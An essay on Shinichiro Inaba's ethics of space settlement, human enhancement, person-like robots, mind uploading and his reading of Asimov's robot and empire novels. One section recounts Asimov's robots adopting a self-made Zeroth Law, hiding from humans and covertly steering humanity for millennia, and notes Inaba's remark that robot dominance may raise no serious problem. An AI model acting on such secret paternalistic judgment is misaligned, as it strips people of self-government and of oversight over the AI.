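# Shinichiro Inaba on human enhancement, mind uploading and posthuman successors to humanity

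## Inaba's starting question: would free people settle in space?

Shinichiro Inaba (稲葉振一郎) is a Japanese social ethicist who writes about what would become of human beings if they or their successors lived permanently beyond Earth. The subject combines three young branches of applied ethics, which deal with space activity, robots, and human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to give healthy people abilities they would not otherwise have. It also raises much older questions about which beings count as people and how far into the future anyone could still recognise their descendants as their own kind.

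Born in Tokyo in 1963, Inaba took a degree in sociology at Hitotsubashi University, did doctoral work in economics at the University of Tokyo and is now a professor at Meiji Gakuin University. His background in economics shows in how often he asks who would pay for a thing, and why. Three of his books deal with space and the human future. *宇宙倫理学入門* (An Introduction to Space Ethics, 2016) is about whether a liberal society would have reason to settle space, and *銀河帝国は必要か？* (Do We Need a Galactic Empire?, 2019) continues the discussion through the novels of Isaac Asimov. In the most recent, *滅亡するかもしれない人類のための倫理学* (Ethics for a Humanity That May Perish), Inaba (2025) turned to transhumanism and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. His lectures and papers include *「コンタクト・パラドックス」とその同類たち* (The "Contact Paradox" and Its Relatives), on whether humanity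 should send messages to extraterrestrials. He had already set out the argument about settlement at length in 2014, in *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* (The Intersection of Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics).

A natural human (自然人) is a person born as a biological human being; Japanese lawyers use the same word to distinguish people from companies. A modified human (改造人間) is a natural human, or a descendant of one, altered by machinery or genetic engineering. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humanity that differs greatly from present humans in body or mind. Posthumans can be robots or software as well as altered biological beings. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, distinguishes them from the "superhumans" of older stories, whose telepathy came from genetic mutation. Transhumanism is the view that people may and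 should use technology to exceed present human limits. In a research note, *世代間倫理の論じ方* (How to Discuss Intergenerational Ethics), Inaba interprets its advocates as wanting to go on living themselves, forever if possible.

### Fiction, forecasting and the range of possible futures

The 2014 paper opens with the difficulty of predicting societies. Scientists typically forecast a system by writing equations for how its variables change and computing its path from the present state. Inaba argues that this is hard to do for societies because new variables appear along the way, as when somebody invents something or a factor once too small to notice becomes too large to ignore. A modeller could add a hidden variable that controls how many variables there are, but Inaba calls this match-fixing (八百長), and it works only in hindsight, when the modeller already knows which variables appeared.

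Inaba proposes the more modest task of sketching the "space of possibilities" (可能性の空間) through which the path might run, instead of computing the path itself. This mostly means listing the factors that could come to matter, a job he assigns to scientific inquiry. Science fiction picks one interesting point in the space and describes it vividly enough for readers to grasp it with everyday intuition. Inaba thinks it fruitless to read a novel as a forecast, though a good one gives the reader some feel for the possibilities around its chosen point.

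Inaba takes hints from science fiction novelists and checks them against physics, economics and applied ethics. He is most interested in a change in the genre. Writers who take current astronomy seriously, he observes, find it hard to send anyone like their readers to the stars. In Stephen Baxter's *The Time Ships* (1995), for example, humanity's descendants colonise the whole galaxy over millions of years with self-copying robot ships, and nobody with a present-day body remains. This is evidence only about novelists, so Inaba still needs an argument that they are right.

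### A premise that nobody has to go

Inaba's argument starts from politics. *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』* (Ohba 2018), a review of Inaba's 2016 book, quotes the book's guiding question: what sort of space development, and above all what sort of settlement, could today's liberal moral philosophy permit? Inaba uses "liberal" in a broad sense, which he described in 2014 as covering a market economy, the rule of law, probably a pluralist democracy, and equal basic rights with liberty at their centre. He assumes that all this will persist however far technology advances.

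Inaba makes this assumption partly for a moral reason, because he wants to describe futures that people with present liberal convictions could at least tolerate. He also expects that future society will in fact stay roughly like this. Either reason could fail without the other, so the distinction matters when assessing criticisms of his view.

If the premise holds, people leave Earth only by choice. Inaba therefore sets aside planetary disasters that force people to leave, although the 2014 paper allows for people who settle elsewhere voluntarily as insurance against one. In the 2016 book he ignored extinction risk altogether, and he later gave two reasons. He wanted to know whether an ordinary liberal society could justify space settlement as a public project, and considering extinction would have confused that question. He also distrusted the argument from extinction risk as too strong,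 because almost any policy looks justified once someone says it prevents the end of humanity.

Apart from disaster, the traditional reason for leaving Earth is overcrowding. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed giant orbiting habitats in the 1970s because he assumed that population would soon outgrow the planet. Inaba replies that growth has slowed sharply this century and that forecasters expect population to level off in this century or the next. Better mining and more efficient use of materials have also pushed back resource limits. He sees no great pressure to move into space for at least a century or two.

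Inaba doubts that riches in space would pull people out either. In the past, new land often did so by feeding more children, who then filled it. The demographic transition, the shift from many births and many deaths to few of each, ended this pattern. Families in industrial societies spend extra wealth on higher living standards and schooling, and Inaba expects them to do the same with wealth from the asteroids. Inaba (2015), in *宇宙倫理学の試み* (An Attempt at Space Ethics), a lecture at Kochi University of Technology, was harsher. He told the students that no resource in space repays the cost of carrying it back to Earth, that robots can do the science, and that crewed flight may end up as an impractical luxury.

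Inaba writes that population will level off unless lifespans lengthen dramatically. This qualification deserves more attention than he gives it, because transhumanists hope for exactly this. If they succeeded, the old population pressure could return in a society already used to altering bodies.

On Inaba's account, settlement is then a matter of taste. It depends on how many people would pay the building costs and give up nearly every convenience of a connected planet to found their own distant community. Inaba compares this with the American philosopher Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", under which people freely form whatever communities they like and tolerate the others. Some people would surely want that, but most would need good pay and a career to come home to.

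### Three distances from Earth

How much settlers would have to give up depends on how far they go, and in the 2014 paper Inaba considers settlements at increasing distances, in stages. Much of the difference between stages is how long a message takes to arrive.

Inside the Moon's orbit, the communication delay is only seconds. People can hold a conversation across it, though steering a machine by remote control would be nearly impossible or at least impractical. Inaba expects few permanent homes here, and he thinks the region's law could remain similar to aviation law. If towns did grow, they might occupy asteroids that engineers had towed to the Lagrange points, the five places where an object can keep a stable position relative to Earth and the Moon. Towing them would be very expensive, and the good spots would soon run out. A town of tens of thousands might even claim to be a state, which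 would be a hard problem for international law. Its people would still belong to Earth's society in culture and in body.

Settlement of the wider solar system is several centuries off, perhaps a thousand years, if it happens at all. Inaba compares three possible homes. A free-floating habitat of O'Neill's type can grow its own food but has no ore. A domed city on a planet or moon has ore but must lift everything it exports against gravity. A hollowed-out asteroid does best, because the settlers live inside their own mine and the rock shields them from radiation. They would still have to trade, since one asteroid is rich in metal and another in water, and within a few decades or at most a few centuries they would have dug their home away and would need to find another.

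Settlers who leave an asteroid in its own orbit avoid having to move it, but their radio signals take minutes or more to reach Earth. Inaba discussed this delay in a passage he contributed to *宇宙倫理学の現状と展望* (The Present State and Prospects of Space Ethics), a survey of the field by Kureha, Iseda and colleagues from late 2015. He wrote that live conversation stops and people go back to exchanging packaged messages, as they did when letters were the only means. In his account, human groups scattered over the globe and grew apart before there were cities and writing. Empires, trade and telecommunications have since brought them back together, and asteroid settlement would make them grow apart again.

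Space settlement could also happen without anyone intending it. Inaba imagines a mining or research base so large that people stay longer, have children, and eventually make it their home. After a few centuries, its people could differ from those on Earth in body as well as custom. He does not treat this as certain, since people who depend on machinery for every breath might protect their artificial Earth-like environment more carefully than any city on Earth protects its own, and so change little biologically.

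That conservative option is barely available for interstellar travel. Inaba supposes a ship that reaches a few percent of the speed of light and a target about ten light years away, and concludes that the trip would take centuries. As an illustration with round figures that are not his, a ship at 5 percent of light speed would take 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 years to travel ten light years, not counting the time spent speeding up and slowing down. A crew that means to return must also carry fuel to brake at the target, set off again and perhaps brake once more at home.

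No natural human could live through an interstellar voyage. Without safe hibernation or lifespans about ten times as long as today's, the ship has to be a small society that raises several generations on board. Unlike an asteroid colony in trouble, it cannot call for help or give up and go home. Inaba points out that no human group has ever had to carry one project through several centuries without those options. The likely return is knowledge or the satisfaction of an ideal, and certainly not cargo. Altering the travellers, which was one possibility among others for asteroid settlement, becomes close to unavoidable for interstellar travel.

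### Changing the settlers instead of the surroundings

Settlers would therefore have to either rebuild Earth's conditions wherever they went or redesign people to live without them. Inaba's most extreme example of the second option is a proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined a whole ecosystem adapted to vacuum. Its plants would photosynthesise in open space and draw nutrients from asteroids or Saturn's rings, and humans engineered to survive without air would live among them. These humans could not have children with people from Earth, breathe the same air or eat the same food, and when the two groups met, one would have to wear spacesuits.

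Even modification far short of that extreme has a social cost. In Inaba's comparison, modifying people to live without an Earth-like environment is cheaper only if the direct cost of modifying them, plus the social cost of having done so, is less than the cost of building and maintaining such an environment for natural humans. Enthusiasts leave out the social cost. Inaba grants that the direct cost of modification may well be lower than the cost of the environment, but a body that suits an asteroid may suit ordinary human society badly, and somebody has to prevent that harm, compensate for it or endure it. He therefore does not claim that modification saves money overall. He gives no figures for any of the three costs, and the comparison could go either way.

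In the 2015 lecture, Inaba considers the same drawback from the settler's point of view. A person who adapts permanently to an alien place risks no longer fitting in with the majority. Inaba thinks nobody would do this unless they already had no way back, or had a reason to survive even if it meant breaking with human society. He then considers people who alter themselves for amusement or beauty, as an extension of cosmetic surgery.

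These people matter to the argument because S is not fixed. In a society where many kinds of body already mix, one more unusual body puts its owner at little disadvantage, and volunteers for harsh places become easier to find. A government keen on space might conclude that it should create such a society. Inaba objects that this gets the priorities backwards, and that a liberal order cannot remake its population to suit a space programme. If such a society develops on its own, settlement becomes cheaper as a side effect.

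Inaba drew a provisional conclusion from all this in 2014. He thought that if human beings want to keep roughly the bodies they have, they had better limit themselves to research and mining in space and give up on permanent homes there. The conclusion changes if they drop that condition or stop caring much about it. He was judging whether settling space is worthwhile, and he nowhere says it would be wrong in itself. He later described the view in the 2016 book as on the sceptical side, because it gave natural humans a minor part even in exploration and mining, with intelligent machines in the lead. The 2019 book added a possible motive for settlement, escape from a tightly controlled society on Earth, but did not retract the difficulties he had raised.

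### Ohba's three objections

Hirotsugu Ohba, who belonged to the same Kyoto-based research group on space ethics as Inaba, admired the 2016 book's scope, but his review raises three problems with the liberal premise it rests on. Inaba's 2014 paper, written four years before the review, already contains much of what is needed to answer them in its closing pages.

Ohba first observes that no liberal state is purely liberal. Each also relies on other things, including nationalism, which has driven space programmes, while liberalism may even have held them back. Ohba concludes that an ethics of settlement should examine nationalism on equal terms with liberalism. Inaba states that his conclusions hold only so far as society stays within a broadly liberal order, and he doubts whether present societies are liberal enough. This works as a defence of the moral filter, because showing that governments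 go to space for national glory does not show that liberal principles would approve. It is a weaker defence of his forecast. If nationalism pays for the rockets, settlements may appear that a free market in careers would never have produced, and Inaba's estimate of how many people would go then assumes conditions that don't hold.

The next objection is that a liberal society might settle space without any public project, because limited government leaves private people free to act, and companies and enthusiasts already have plans. Inaba can accept this, since his account allows for people who pay their own way and for communities that want to be left alone. He only doubts that there would be many of them. Ohba is more worried about what the early arrivals would do. Even if there were few of them, their habits could become rules that favour them, shut out latecomers or even threaten the people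 who stayed on Earth. In his 2014 paper, Inaba identifies the creation of territorial order in space as a hard problem for international law, but he does not solve it.

Last, Ohba suspects that liberalism may not last, since it is a product of modern conditions on Earth. In a spacecraft, anybody can kill everybody by making a hole in the wall, so the rights that people enjoy on a planet may not survive there. He allows that sturdier ships might restore some freedom, though perhaps of another kind, and that new surroundings could produce a new ethics altogether. The danger of a hole in the wall is the weaker part of his argument, since every liberal state forbids people to kill their neighbours and a strict safety code on a ship applies the same rule. The real problem may be that settlers cannot leave. The survey by Kureha and colleagues describes a 1988 article by Fredrick Young on labour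 relations in space, which likens a colony to a company town whose owner also controls the ships, so that workers are not free to leave. Young proposes guaranteeing them regular trips to Earth and a passage home when they retire.

Inaba sees the same danger. For most of history, forced migration, above all the slave trade, was the usual way to populate colonies. Free movement became the norm only from the nineteenth century, and forced labour has never disappeared. He sees no guarantee that space will be different, especially at the outer frontier, which inspectors and help cannot easily reach and where people may be isolated by accident or on purpose. Inaba therefore agrees with Ohba that liberal conditions may fail there, but he treats that failure as a wrong to prevent rather than a reason to expect different morals. He adds that enhancement under such conditions would be highly problematic.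 A miner who depends on one employer for air, wages and the journey home could not easily refuse an operation that the job requires.

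## People modified, built or uploaded for life in space

A robot built for the same mine would have even less say than the miner, because its makers would choose its body, abilities and job before it existed. Inaba reaches this problem by considering interstellar exploration, where robots look most useful.

### A robot explorer that has to judge alone

Machines would almost certainly be the first to visit another star, since no natural human could survive the voyage. In a 2014 paper, Inaba explains that the trip becomes much easier without people. With no crew to keep alive or bring home, engineers can make the probe very small, launch it from a fixed catapult instead of giving it an engine, and perhaps bring it close to the speed of light. The probe would be hard to control because signals take years to travel between stars. The radio link would be useful only for sending back results.

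Programmers could prepare much of the mission in advance. Astronomers can learn enough about a planetary system from light years away for programmers to write routines for entering orbit and perhaps for landing. Moving around on the surface would require more judgment, and meeting living things would require even more. Inaba thinks observers on Earth could detect a civilisation that used radio, but would probably miss one that had not yet industrialised until a probe was in orbit above it. As a precaution, the probe could stay in orbit for years or decades while people on Earth studied its data and decided what to do. Once it had landed and met somebody, it could no longer wait for instructions. Inaba concludes that the best preparation for that meeting is a robot with the full intellectual abilities of a human being.

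He does not claim that exploration depends on such a robot, and his argument leaves only a narrow need for one. Searches have made it very unlikely that anyone within a few tens of light years uses radio, and a simpler probe is enough to study planets. In the 2015 lecture he added that sending a probe to look for intelligent life makes sense only if observers on Earth have first found a strong candidate.

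Inaba has in mind a person-like robot, whose reason and will oblige us to treat it as a person with rights. He leaves open whether anyone can build one, but says a machine counts as a person if people cannot help treating it as one. He thinks a being can acquire reason and a sense of self only by dealing with others who have them, so the robot would have to grow up in human society, in a body that people felt comfortable around. A body suited to an alien planet would hardly meet that requirement. Inaba finds a solution in Naoki Urasawa's manga *PLUTO*, where even the huge fighting robots keep a second, human-looking body for everyday life.

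### Who may own a person?

Inaba argues that if a space agency orders a person-like robot, it would be slavery for either the agency or the manufacturer to own it. A manufacturer that freed the robot as soon as it was finished would violate nobody's rights but could not recover the cost. Prototypes are less of a problem, because their developers would bring them up with care and the public would presumably share the expense. The problem becomes serious when factories can mass-produce such robots and somebody has to buy them.

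The explorer's usefulness explains why somebody would want a person-like robot, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may create a person for a fixed task and compel that person to do it. A larger budget doesn't settle this either. In Inaba's view, restricting a person's rights is either never permissible or permissible only with proper compensation, and that compensation is then part of the cost.

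In the lecture, Inaba remarked that among so many people a few eccentrics would volunteer even for a suicidal mission, and they could take responsibility for the choice. A robot designed for the mission has never had the option of another life. So, oddly, people would have to be more careful with the robot than with the human volunteer, because the robot begins life under their guardianship, as a child does.

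Inaba's answer follows from that comparison. In the 2014 paper, he notes that people have children for several reasons, including support in old age, someone to inherit the family business, and love. Under modern ideas of rights, parents may hope for these things and steer a child towards them, but may not force the child. Inaba suggests treating person-like robots in much the same way, with a person allowed to control one for a limited time on condition that it later goes free. He compares this to the position of freed slaves and of indentured servants, who worked for a master for a set term.

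In the main text, Inaba treats the relationship between owner and robot much like parenthood. His proposal in an appendix is closer to indenture, because the owner may keep the robot at work until it has repaid the investment. The owner should then release it if it wants to be free and has the abilities that freedom requires. If both want to continue, they can agree on ordinary employment.

Only the first version fits his premise of equal basic rights. Parents cannot bill their children for their upbringing and hold them until they pay. A natural human held this way would be a bonded labourer who had never signed a contract. Inaba cannot easily say that robots are different because their makers build limits into them, since he argues that nature also limits humans and that such limits do not separate the two. But if the owner may not demand repayment, the question of cost comes back. The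 most likely buyer is someone who simply wants a child, and Inaba expects nearly all such people to have or adopt one.

Inaba writes that owners' good intentions will not keep the system stable, and that robots will have to demand their rights themselves. Even after robots win those rights, he expects humans to abuse them often, and far more cruelly than they have abused slaves, servants and children. Anyone who believes this forecast has another strong reason not to start the industry. Inaba does not draw that conclusion from it, though elsewhere in the paper he says that making no artificial persons at all is a reasonable choice.

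### Consent to a new body

Inaba sees almost the same problem in human enhancement. Altering a human being for work in space also means producing a person with special functions for somebody's purpose. For people already alive, even a very simple liberal principle requires informed consent. He says engineering people before birth is far harder to justify, if it can be justified at all.

He gives little argument for this last point, but the reason is easy to see. The child can't be asked beforehand, and grows up in a body that others chose for a job that others wanted done. The survey by Kureha and colleagues describes a related worry of the British ethicist Tony Milligan, about people who are born and die aboard a ship bound for another star, without choosing the voyage or enjoying the destination. Milligan thinks it matters most whether the descendants of settlers would have good enough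 lives. This test might allow some changes before birth, such as radiation resistance that did no harm on Earth, but a body that could survive only in one company's mine would be much harder to defend.

Robots have one great advantage over modified humans. Inaba supposes that a robot's mind could move between bodies, or stay on a network and operate bodies by remote control, whereas a modified human's mind remains tied to a brain. A robot could therefore put on a body for deep space and later take it off. This should make robots dramatically cheaper to recruit, but they would still have to give informed consent, and the cost of employing them would have to include a reward that made the work worthwhile for them.

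### Where the volunteers would come from

If nobody can be forced to go, a mission depends on volunteers. Inaba had already argued that modified humans would volunteer more readily in a society where unusual bodies were common. In the lecture he asked what kind of society would contain a robot eccentric enough to volunteer for a one-way trip. His answer was a society where many robots lived among people every day, similar enough to humans to keep them company but plainly different, and where a good number of natural humans had probably altered their bodies too. Such a society would already have met most of the cost of accommodating robots.

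Inaba objects to creating a mixed society for the sake of space, and he extends this objection to robots, where it is arguably stronger. To get a few robot volunteers, a government would have to create a whole population of persons in the hope that some of them would go. This would repeat, on a much larger scale, the wrong of creating a person specifically to explore space.

He also doubts that person-like robots will ever be numerous, since anyone who needs a person can raise a child. In his part of the survey, Inaba points out that a person-like robot might cost as much as raising a child and still have no job in which it had an advantage over both ordinary people and mindless machines. At the time, he was still considering whether deep space might provide such a job.

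In the 2014 paper, Inaba guesses that most autonomous robots will be about as independent as a working animal or a pet. He compares them to sheepdogs, which do skilled work but cannot sign a contract for their owner or be held responsible for a mistake. Sheepdogs can also work unsupervised, so how long a machine or software agent can work unaided does not determine whether it is a person. Inaba thinks these robots may be harder for ethics than person-like ones, which people would eventually have to treat as people. Modern law divides the world into persons and things, and an animal-level robot fits neither category well. He expects its treatment to depend on care and training, much as with animals, because rights and duties would not apply.

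### Greg Egan's uploads, and how they might earn a living

An upload is a mind copied from a human brain and body and run as software. In a 2023 essay on Asimov, Inaba explains why uploads would suit space travel. A ship that carried only software would need no life support and might have about the mass of one person. Its passengers could return as data sent by radio, so the ship would need no fuel for the journey home.

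Inaba relies on the Australian novelist Greg Egan for a picture of such people. Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) has three main kinds of human. "Fleshers" are biological, though many have altered genes. "Gleisners" are minds running in robot bodies, and "citizens" are bodiless software living inside computers called polises. When a burst of gamma rays strikes Earth, only the fleshers suffer catastrophic harm. The citizens later send out a thousand ships, each with a copy of an entire polis, and sleep until the automatic pilot finds something interesting.

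In *Diaspora*, a gleisner can easily become a citizen and vice versa, but a flesher who becomes either cannot go back. The scan destroys the flesher's body. In *Permutation City* (1994), set when the technology is new, the body survives the scan, but the copy still cannot move into a biological body. Inaba considers the one-way passage more important than what happens to the body.

The first uploads in *Permutation City*, whom Egan calls Copies, must buy time on computers that give priority to the living. They pay mostly with income from money they invested while alive. When prices rise, ordinary Copies slow themselves down, switch off some of their senses or stop running for a while. Even the richest experience at most one year for every ten that pass outside. The citizens of *Diaspora*, by contrast, own their computers and think tens or hundreds of times faster than fleshers.

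Inaba is interested in societies that might lie between those of the two novels. He argues that the Copies live off their savings because they are too slow for anyone to hire. Uploads who ran at human speed or faster could process information for the physical world, operate robots in dangerous places, or play characters in virtual theme parks. They would still need humans and robots with bodies to build and maintain the computers. In his view, this mutual dependence could keep a society of uploads stable, whereas the communities of *Diaspora* are self-sufficient and mostly leave one another alone.

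The argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that in an hour an upload can write 100 reports or, using a robot body, cook 10 meals, while a natural human can write 1 report or cook 1 meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the upload could write 10 reports, but the human could write only 1. Both gain if the human cooks and the upload gives between 1 and 10 reports for each meal. If it gives 5, the human gets 5 reports for one hour of cooking instead of five hours of writing, and the upload gets a meal for 3 minutes of writing instead of 6 minutes of cooking.

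Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that the human could live on the proceeds, because wealthy uploads may also bid for the land and energy the human needs. Inaba expects that artificial people would probably come to outnumber natural humans and surpass them in ability. He says comparative advantage would still hold, but he ends by asking what natural humans would then have left to sell, and does not answer the question.

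### Is the copy the same person?

Anyone offered a place on one of these ships would want to know whether they would be the one making the journey. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), an essay on *Permutation City*, begins with a passage from the novel about where the line falls between transforming oneself and dying. Inaba's most useful material on this is in his note on intergenerational ethics, but he discusses personal identity there for other reasons and does not apply it to uploading, so the applications below are not his.

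He starts from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that no unchanging self lasts from birth to death. Instead there is the R-relation, the links of memory and character between mental states at different times. These links are strong over short periods and fade over long ones. Parfit thought them more important than identity and saw no reason in principle why they could not run from one body to another. A person with two successors would have reason to care about both and need not worry about which was the real one. This is encouraging for uploading, because a faithful copy would have the R-relation to the person scanned whether or not the scan destroyed the body.

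Inaba tests the idea with a case that the Japanese philosopher Hitoshi Nagai adapted from Bernard Williams. Surgeons replace all of A's memories with B's while A stays conscious throughout. On Parfit's account, this wrongs A because it cuts A's R-relation. If the surgeons also give A's memories to B, both sets of links continue in exchanged bodies, and nothing very bad has happened apart from the inconvenience. Yet within a single stream of experience, somebody who used to think of themselves as A gradually came to think of themselves as B. Inaba concludes that the R-relation describes people from the outside and can leave out this stream.

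He then considers a machine that makes a perfect duplicate of A. A and the duplicate remember the same past, and each experiences an unbroken stream of consciousness reaching back to before the copying. But the streams are separate, and Inaba regards A and the duplicate as two different people. He thinks this first-person stream may be what people really want to preserve, but admits that nobody can observe it objectively, so moral philosophy may be unable to address it.

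If he is right, the scan in *Permutation City* produces somebody else, and the person who was scanned will still die one day. The scan in *Diaspora* also produces a copy, and it is hard to see how destroying the original would move the original's consciousness into it. A follower of Parfit would reply that the person scanned has lost nothing worth caring about. Asking the upload would not settle the dispute, because whichever side is right, it would remember being scanned and feel that it had survived.

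The dispute also affects consent. Suppose a volunteer agrees to have an upload of themselves sent on a one-way mission. If the R-relation is what counts, the agreement may still hold, since the upload remembers making it. If the upload is a different person, the volunteer has consented on somebody else's behalf, and the upload is in the same position as the robot built for the mission. A careful space programme could ask the upload again before launch, but the question would be fair only if the programme was prepared to pay to keep the upload running at home after a refusal.

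## Asimov's galactic empire and the reasons to leave Earth

Robots, altered bodies and uploads might get people or their successors to other stars, but someone would still need a reason to send them. Inaba raises this question in the title of his 2019 book, *Do We Need a Galactic Empire?*, and discusses it in the English paper on Isaac Asimov that he first drafted in January of that year. Asimov began with two unconnected sets of stories, one about robots and one about a human empire that fills the galaxy and has no robots. When he joined them in the 1980s, he had to explain why the robots had disappeared.

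### Robots that hide from the people they protect

Asimov's robots obey Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless this would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the first two. In the early stories, robots work exactly as designed, and only people make mistakes, change and invent things. The later robots can learn, and they start to ask what serving human beings involves.

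In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard work out a new rule, the Zeroth Law, and rank it above the Three Laws of Robotics. It says that a robot may not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. A robot may now put the species ahead of any one person. But as Giskard says, humanity is an abstract idea, so a robot has to judge in each case what the word covers.

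The robots eventually conclude that their help is making people weak, and they withdraw from sight so that humans will have to rely on themselves. But they are unwilling to risk human extinction, so Daneel stays in hiding for twenty thousand years, watching over humanity and intervening when he thinks it necessary. By then, in Inaba's reading, the robots have become another sort of humanity that reasons, suffers and makes hard choices, and the citizens of the empire already live in a posthuman civilisation without knowing it.

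### Spacers, Settlers and Solaria

Inaba finds three possible futures in the stories. The Spacers are long-lived people who colonise other planets with the help of robots. The Settlers are short-lived and expand without robots. Solaria is a single planet where the most extreme Spacers have withdrawn into a small, perfectly controlled paradise. Asimov's plot is mostly about the rivalry between Spacers and Settlers, which the Settlers win with secret help from robots. Inaba thinks Solaria raises the deeper question, because Spacers and Settlers both assume that humanity should expand.

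Asimov argues against the Spacers that people who depend on robots decline. Inaba considers this objection weak. By this point in the novels, robots have acquired the creativity that once set humans apart, and he writes that "no serious problem arises" if they dominate biological humans, even if those humans have declined. He is commenting on the novels and does not propose this as a policy. He adds that the Spacers' contempt for Settlers, which Asimov portrays as racism, may not be essential to their way of life.

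Even as a comment on the novels, the remark may or may not hold, depending on the kind of decline. Perhaps nobody would be wronged if people simply had fewer children and robots carried on their culture, but a liberal of Inaba's kind would have an obvious objection if robots ruled people who wanted to govern themselves. Daneel and the other robots withdraw partly because they recognise this objection.

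Whether Solaria is better than the empire depends on whether one judges a world by its average happiness per person, as average utilitarians do, or by its total happiness, as total utilitarians do. Inaba puts Solaria's population at 10,000 at most and the empire's at around a quadrillion, which is a hundred billion times as many. Suppose, with invented scores, that the average Solarian's life rates 90 out of 100 and the average imperial citizen's rates 50. An average utilitarian would prefer Solaria, but a total utilitarian would prefer the empire, because its total is 10¹⁵ × 50 = 5 × 10¹⁶ and Solaria's is 10,000 × 90 = 900,000.

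The margin is so large that the quality of life in the empire hardly affects the result. On these figures, the empire's total would still be higher if its citizens averaged a billionth of a point each. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small one whose lives are excellent. This is Brad Tabas's main complaint in *[To] the last [be] human* (2023) against the philosopher William MacAskill's case for settling space. Tabas argues that any such case should rest on the quality of life that settlement offers to a finite number of mortal, vulnerable beings like us.

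Inaba notes that Asimov hardly argues against Solaria. The Solarians are intolerant, and their robots do not count outsiders as human, so the Three Laws do not protect outsiders. But a small, happy community need not behave like that. Asimov's other possible reason is psychohistory, a fictional science that uses statistics to predict the empire's future and therefore needs a vast population. Inaba asks whether it needs a quadrillion people, and points out that a government with 10,000 citizens could deal with each of them individually.

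### Does a larger population make people happier?

Inaba's own argument against Solaria is based on diversity. People who spread across many environments have to adapt to them, and over time they become more varied in culture and probably in body. Some readers will value that variety for itself. Inaba argues that it is also useful to utilitarians, who value only happiness. He claims that if two societies are alike in everything but size, the larger will produce more art, science and inventions, which in the long run will raise average happiness as well as the total.

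If he is right, the hypothetical scores above would change over time. Once inventions had raised the empire's average above 90, an average utilitarian would choose it too. Inaba suggests that one might take this as an argument for total over average utilitarianism, but that seems wrong, because average utilitarians who learned that the empire would also have the higher average could support it without changing their theory.

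The claim about population has some merit. A cure takes no more work to discover when a billion people need it than when a thousand do, so everybody gains from living among more potential discoverers. But Inaba offers no evidence about how far the gain continues, and his qualification that other conditions be equal is a large one. A larger population needs more land and energy if each person is to have as much as before. Discoveries also have to reach the people who could use them, and news of a cure found a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive. The distance that lets settlements develop differently also makes it harder for them to share what they learn.

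Besides, nobody today has to choose between Solaria and a galactic empire. Earth has more than eight billion people, thousands of languages and many ways of life. Someone who rejects Solaria because 10,000 people would stagnate can be content with Earth, unless Earth is about to become more like Solaria. Inaba finds a way that might happen in the novel set latest in the story of Asimov's empire.

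### Galaxia, a single mind for the whole species

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel is worn out by guarding humanity and wants to merge all human minds into one, called Galaxia. He has already tried this on one planet, Gaia. The merger would solve his old problem with the Zeroth Law, because humanity would become a definite being that a robot could protect. Daneel leaves the choice to Trevize, who has always valued individuality and dislikes Gaia. Trevize nevertheless chooses Galaxia, because he expects humans to meet rivals from other galaxies one day and thinks only a united species could survive the competition.

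A utilitarian can defend this choice, because guaranteeing individuals' freedom is no use to them if the species is destroyed. Merging minds might not even harm anyone, if Parfit was right that a person is a collection of connected experiences. On that view, Inaba explains, the merger could gather everyone's experiences into a single huge consciousness without killing them or losing any of their pleasures.

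Inaba still rejects Galaxia, and thinks he can do so without appealing to the dignity of persons. He argues that utilitarians care about every being that can feel pleasure and pain, including any intelligent beings from other galaxies. On this view, giving up everything for the survival of one species is a kind of chauvinism, much like that of the Spacers and Solarians. This is a good reason not to rank human survival above everybody else's, but people could accept it and still prepare a defence. Inaba also thinks the threat is unreal, because contact with another civilisation is extremely unlikely and, across such distances, would rarely involve more than exchanging information.

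Inaba next objects that a merged humanity would lose the benefits of diversity. A defender might answer that Galaxia would preserve the contents of every mind, including the differences between them. Inaba does not discuss this reply. The best response is probably that separate societies can try many plans at once and see which fail, while a single mind would commit everybody to the plan it chose.

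The speed of light is a more decisive obstacle. Asimov's characters can travel and communicate faster than light, but in reality a signal would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, far too slow for a single mind to remain unified. Inaba concludes that a merger could cover one planet at most, and that a Gaia confined to one planet would differ little from Solaria. The real options are therefore an integrated society on one world or a loose network of independent communities too far apart for anyone to merge or rule them all.

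### Escape from a society that means well

This conclusion gave Inaba a motive for settlement that his 2016 book had lacked. At the end of the Asimov paper, he supposes that the connected society settlers must give up becomes totalitarian and destroys individual identity and cultural diversity, perhaps with the best intentions. People would then want to be cut off from it, and they might even leave as a precaution, before the danger became real.

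In a later summary of the 2019 book, Inaba traces this danger to ever better communication networks. In his paper on contact with extraterrestrials, he explains that surveillance and control on Earth work through fast two-way connections. He expects signals to be delayed and weakened over long distances, which would keep surveillance and control from reaching colonies in deep space.

Signal delay would prevent officials on Earth from watching colonists or operating machines around them in real time, but Earth could still govern the colony. The Spanish crown ruled Peru through letters that took months to arrive, and a future state could station its own police or robots in the colony. A regime with total control over Earth would also control the launch sites, so escape makes most sense for people who leave while a free society still lets them go and who can live without supplies from home.

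Escape has one advantage over other motives for a very long voyage. Inaba discusses a puzzle that the Japanese novelist Issui Ogawa calls the emigrants' paradox. A voyage between stars takes so long, and its reward is so uncertain, that the hope of arriving is probably not enough to make people go. They would have to find life on the ship worthwhile for its own sake, but then they would have little reason to leave it when they arrived. Refugees do not face this problem in the same way, because they have most of what they wanted as soon as they are out of reach.

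### Settlement as insurance against extinction

The most popular reason for settling space is to protect humanity from extinction. Inaba set this reason aside in 2016 because it could justify too much. A government could use it to defend ruinous taxes, or to send settlers who had not agreed to go. In his 2021 note on intergenerational ethics, Inaba added that the argument is not easy to make even without this objection. Some threats to humanity are fairly likely and others negligible, and each has several remedies with their own costs and dangers.

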